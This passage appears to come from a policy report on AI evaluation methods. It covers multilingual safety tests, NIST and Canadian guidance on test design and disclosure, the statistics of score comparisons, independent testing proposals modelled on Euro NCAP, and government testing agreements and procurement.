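A larger exercise followed in early 2025. Its report, *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*, describes more than 6,000 newly translated prompts, which the institutes used to test two open-weight models in ten languages, including Telugu and Kiswahili. The models' safeguards were stronger in some languages than in others. A language model graded the answers, and its grades didn't always match those of human graders. This makes the differences between languages harder to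 interpret, because if the automated grader misses more harmful answers in Telugu than in English, a model will seem safer in Telugu than it is. The institutes concluded that they needed clearer instructions for human graders and translations adapted to local culture.

A third exercise, later in 2025, tested agents. Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led on cybersecurity. The institutes used the exercise mainly to find problems in their methods, so its scores are of limited use for comparing models.

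Members of the network then met industry representatives in San Diego in December 2025, and two months later published a list of practices they agreed on and questions they didn't (NIST, *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas*, 2026). The July guide turned this kind of agreement into instructions for evaluators to number each version of a test, keep complete logs, record the exact code and model version, and check automated graders against human judgement.

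The guide recommends that evaluators tune prompts on one set of questions and compute the final score on another, which would make some comparisons harder. As a rule of thumb, it suggests starting with 70–80% of the items for tuning and 20–30% for the final test. On GPQA Diamond, that would leave only 40 to 59 of the 198 questions for the final test. With 50 questions, a score of 80% has a standard error of about 5.7 percentage points, compared with 2.8 for the full set, and it wouldn't be directly comparable with published scores. For a small benchmark, it would probably be better to tune prompts on similar questions from elsewhere.

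The guide also leaves out much of what regulators most want to know. It doesn't cover how to interpret results or measure how much a model helps a novice, and it refers readers elsewhere for problems specific to testing agents.

### Canada's advice on disclosure

*What information should AI evaluators share?*, published by Canada's industry department (ISED), a member of the network, recommends openness by default. Evaluators should explain the purpose of a test, the method, the model and its settings, the limits of the results, and any relationship with the developer. They should withhold dangerous material, details of successful attacks on safeguards, and some of the test questions. As in the Frontier Model Forum's scheme for ChemBio tests, governments and other trusted bodies can see more than the public, and developers may need to see the weaknesses found in their own models.

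ISED explicitly leaves open how many questions to keep secret. It argues that holding back a few isn't enough, because developers can use the published ones to generate thousands of similar questions for training. A held-out set can also help reveal contamination, but only if its questions are as hard as the public ones.

ISED's advice on uncertainty needs a correction, because overlapping confidence intervals are a poor general test of whether one model is better than another. ISED gives the example of two models that score 83 and 87 on 100 questions, and says there may be no statistical reason to think one is better because their intervals overlap. That's right for 100 questions. With 1,000 questions and the same percentages, the 95% intervals would still overlap slightly, at roughly 81–85% and 85–89%, but the 4-point gap would have a margin of error of 3.1 points. It would therefore be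 statistically significant, even without comparing the models question by question.

NIST is also working on reporting. *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026) offers what NIST calls a "zero draft", an early text meant as a starting point for formal standards bodies. If one adopted it, developers would have an agreed format for describing their models, though following it would probably remain voluntary.

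### The case against calling evaluations standards

Abdu and Jacobs think that when policymakers describe AI evaluations in the language of standards, the evaluations gain an authority they haven't earned. Many haven't gone through the expert consensus process behind a formal standard, and the companies that design and promote them often sell the models being tested. This language can also shift decisions about acceptable risk from elected governments and specialists in privacy or civil rights to people whose expertise is in AI.

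In 2025 the US government renamed its AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and made evaluations central to its work. It has since become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. A safety leaderboard on Hugging Face let users tick boxes for "Ethics" and "Fairness", although there is no settled definition of either. Bias benchmarks, for example, show low agreement with one another, so a rule that required developers to pass "a bias test" would let them pick whichever one suited their model.

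The criticism applies more to AILuminate than to MLPerf, which has written rules, votes and an appeals process of sorts, and measures something engineers can time. MLCommons also has a formal procedure for AILuminate, but deciding which answers about weapons or suicide count as harmful, and which systems to call "Good", is partly a moral and political judgement. A better procedure for running the benchmark can't settle those questions. Governments could still use such a test sensibly if they decided publicly what level of harm to accept and treated the score as evidence.

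### Independent test runners

Others want evaluations to be more like standards, with agreed methods and outside organisations to run them. They argue first that developers have run even the most popular tests inconsistently. On SWE-bench Verified, Anthropic tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 489 of the 500 tasks and later models on all 500. It averaged Claude Opus 4.5's results over five attempts and Opus 4.6's over 25. OpenAI used a subset of 477 tasks for o3-mini and later models, and Google averaged ten attempts for Gemini 3. These differences are not necessarily dishonest, but readers saw the scores side by side in charts.

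Under one proposal, developers would give an independent organisation access to a model at least a week before release. The organisation would run the tests with a standard set-up, and also with the developer's own software if asked, then publish the scores on release day. Several funders would support each organisation, and AI companies would have no seats on its board. Until such organisations exist, developers could agree on common settings for public benchmarks and publish a joint report on old and new models.

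The model for this is Euro NCAP, which has crash-tested cars since 1997. Manufacturers don't have to take part. They attacked the programme at first, saying that no car could earn its top rating, but a Volvo earned it five months later and safety ratings became a selling point. Euro NCAP has revised its tests many times and says that ratings from different periods can't be compared.

AI models are harder to test independently than cars. A tester can buy a car from a dealer, but would have to trust, as SecureBio did, that the model a developer supplied was the one customers would get. Under this proposal, developers would also choose which tests to request, so they could still leave out those they expected to do badly on. A week is enough for most question sets but far too short for a laboratory trial like Active Site's. Having an outsider run a benchmark would make the score more trustworthy,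 but it wouldn't fix flaws in the benchmark itself.

Some outside testing already happens by agreement. *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) reports that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let the US centre test models before release, and that the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations by May. Developers often give it versions with weaker safeguards. The centre also works with Scale AI, and in October they released DualChem, a test of 600 chemistry questions that could have harmless or harmful uses. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* quotes Scale as saying that the data are held out so that models can't have seen them. No developer has to reach a particular score on DualChem.

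International promises are weaker still. On 9 November 2026, six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). They included France, Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, but not the United States, China, Google or Meta. The signatories promised outside testing "where appropriate", with no deadlines or common limits on risk. Two companies could therefore keep the promise while using different tests and releasing models that pose very different levels of danger.

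Government purchasing may be the quickest way to make testing compulsory, because an agency can refuse to buy a model that hasn't been tested. FedScoop's *GSA, NIST team up to evaluate AI before agency deployments* describes a draft contract clause from the General Services Administration, which buys for much of the US government. The clause would let the government test suppliers' models for bias, truthfulness, safety, "unsolicited ideological content" and anything else it chose. The agency didn't answer FedScoop's questions about how it would score the models or whether it would publish the results. If it keeps the scoring method and results secret, suppliers will have to take the tests, but other buyers won't be able to use the scores to compare models.
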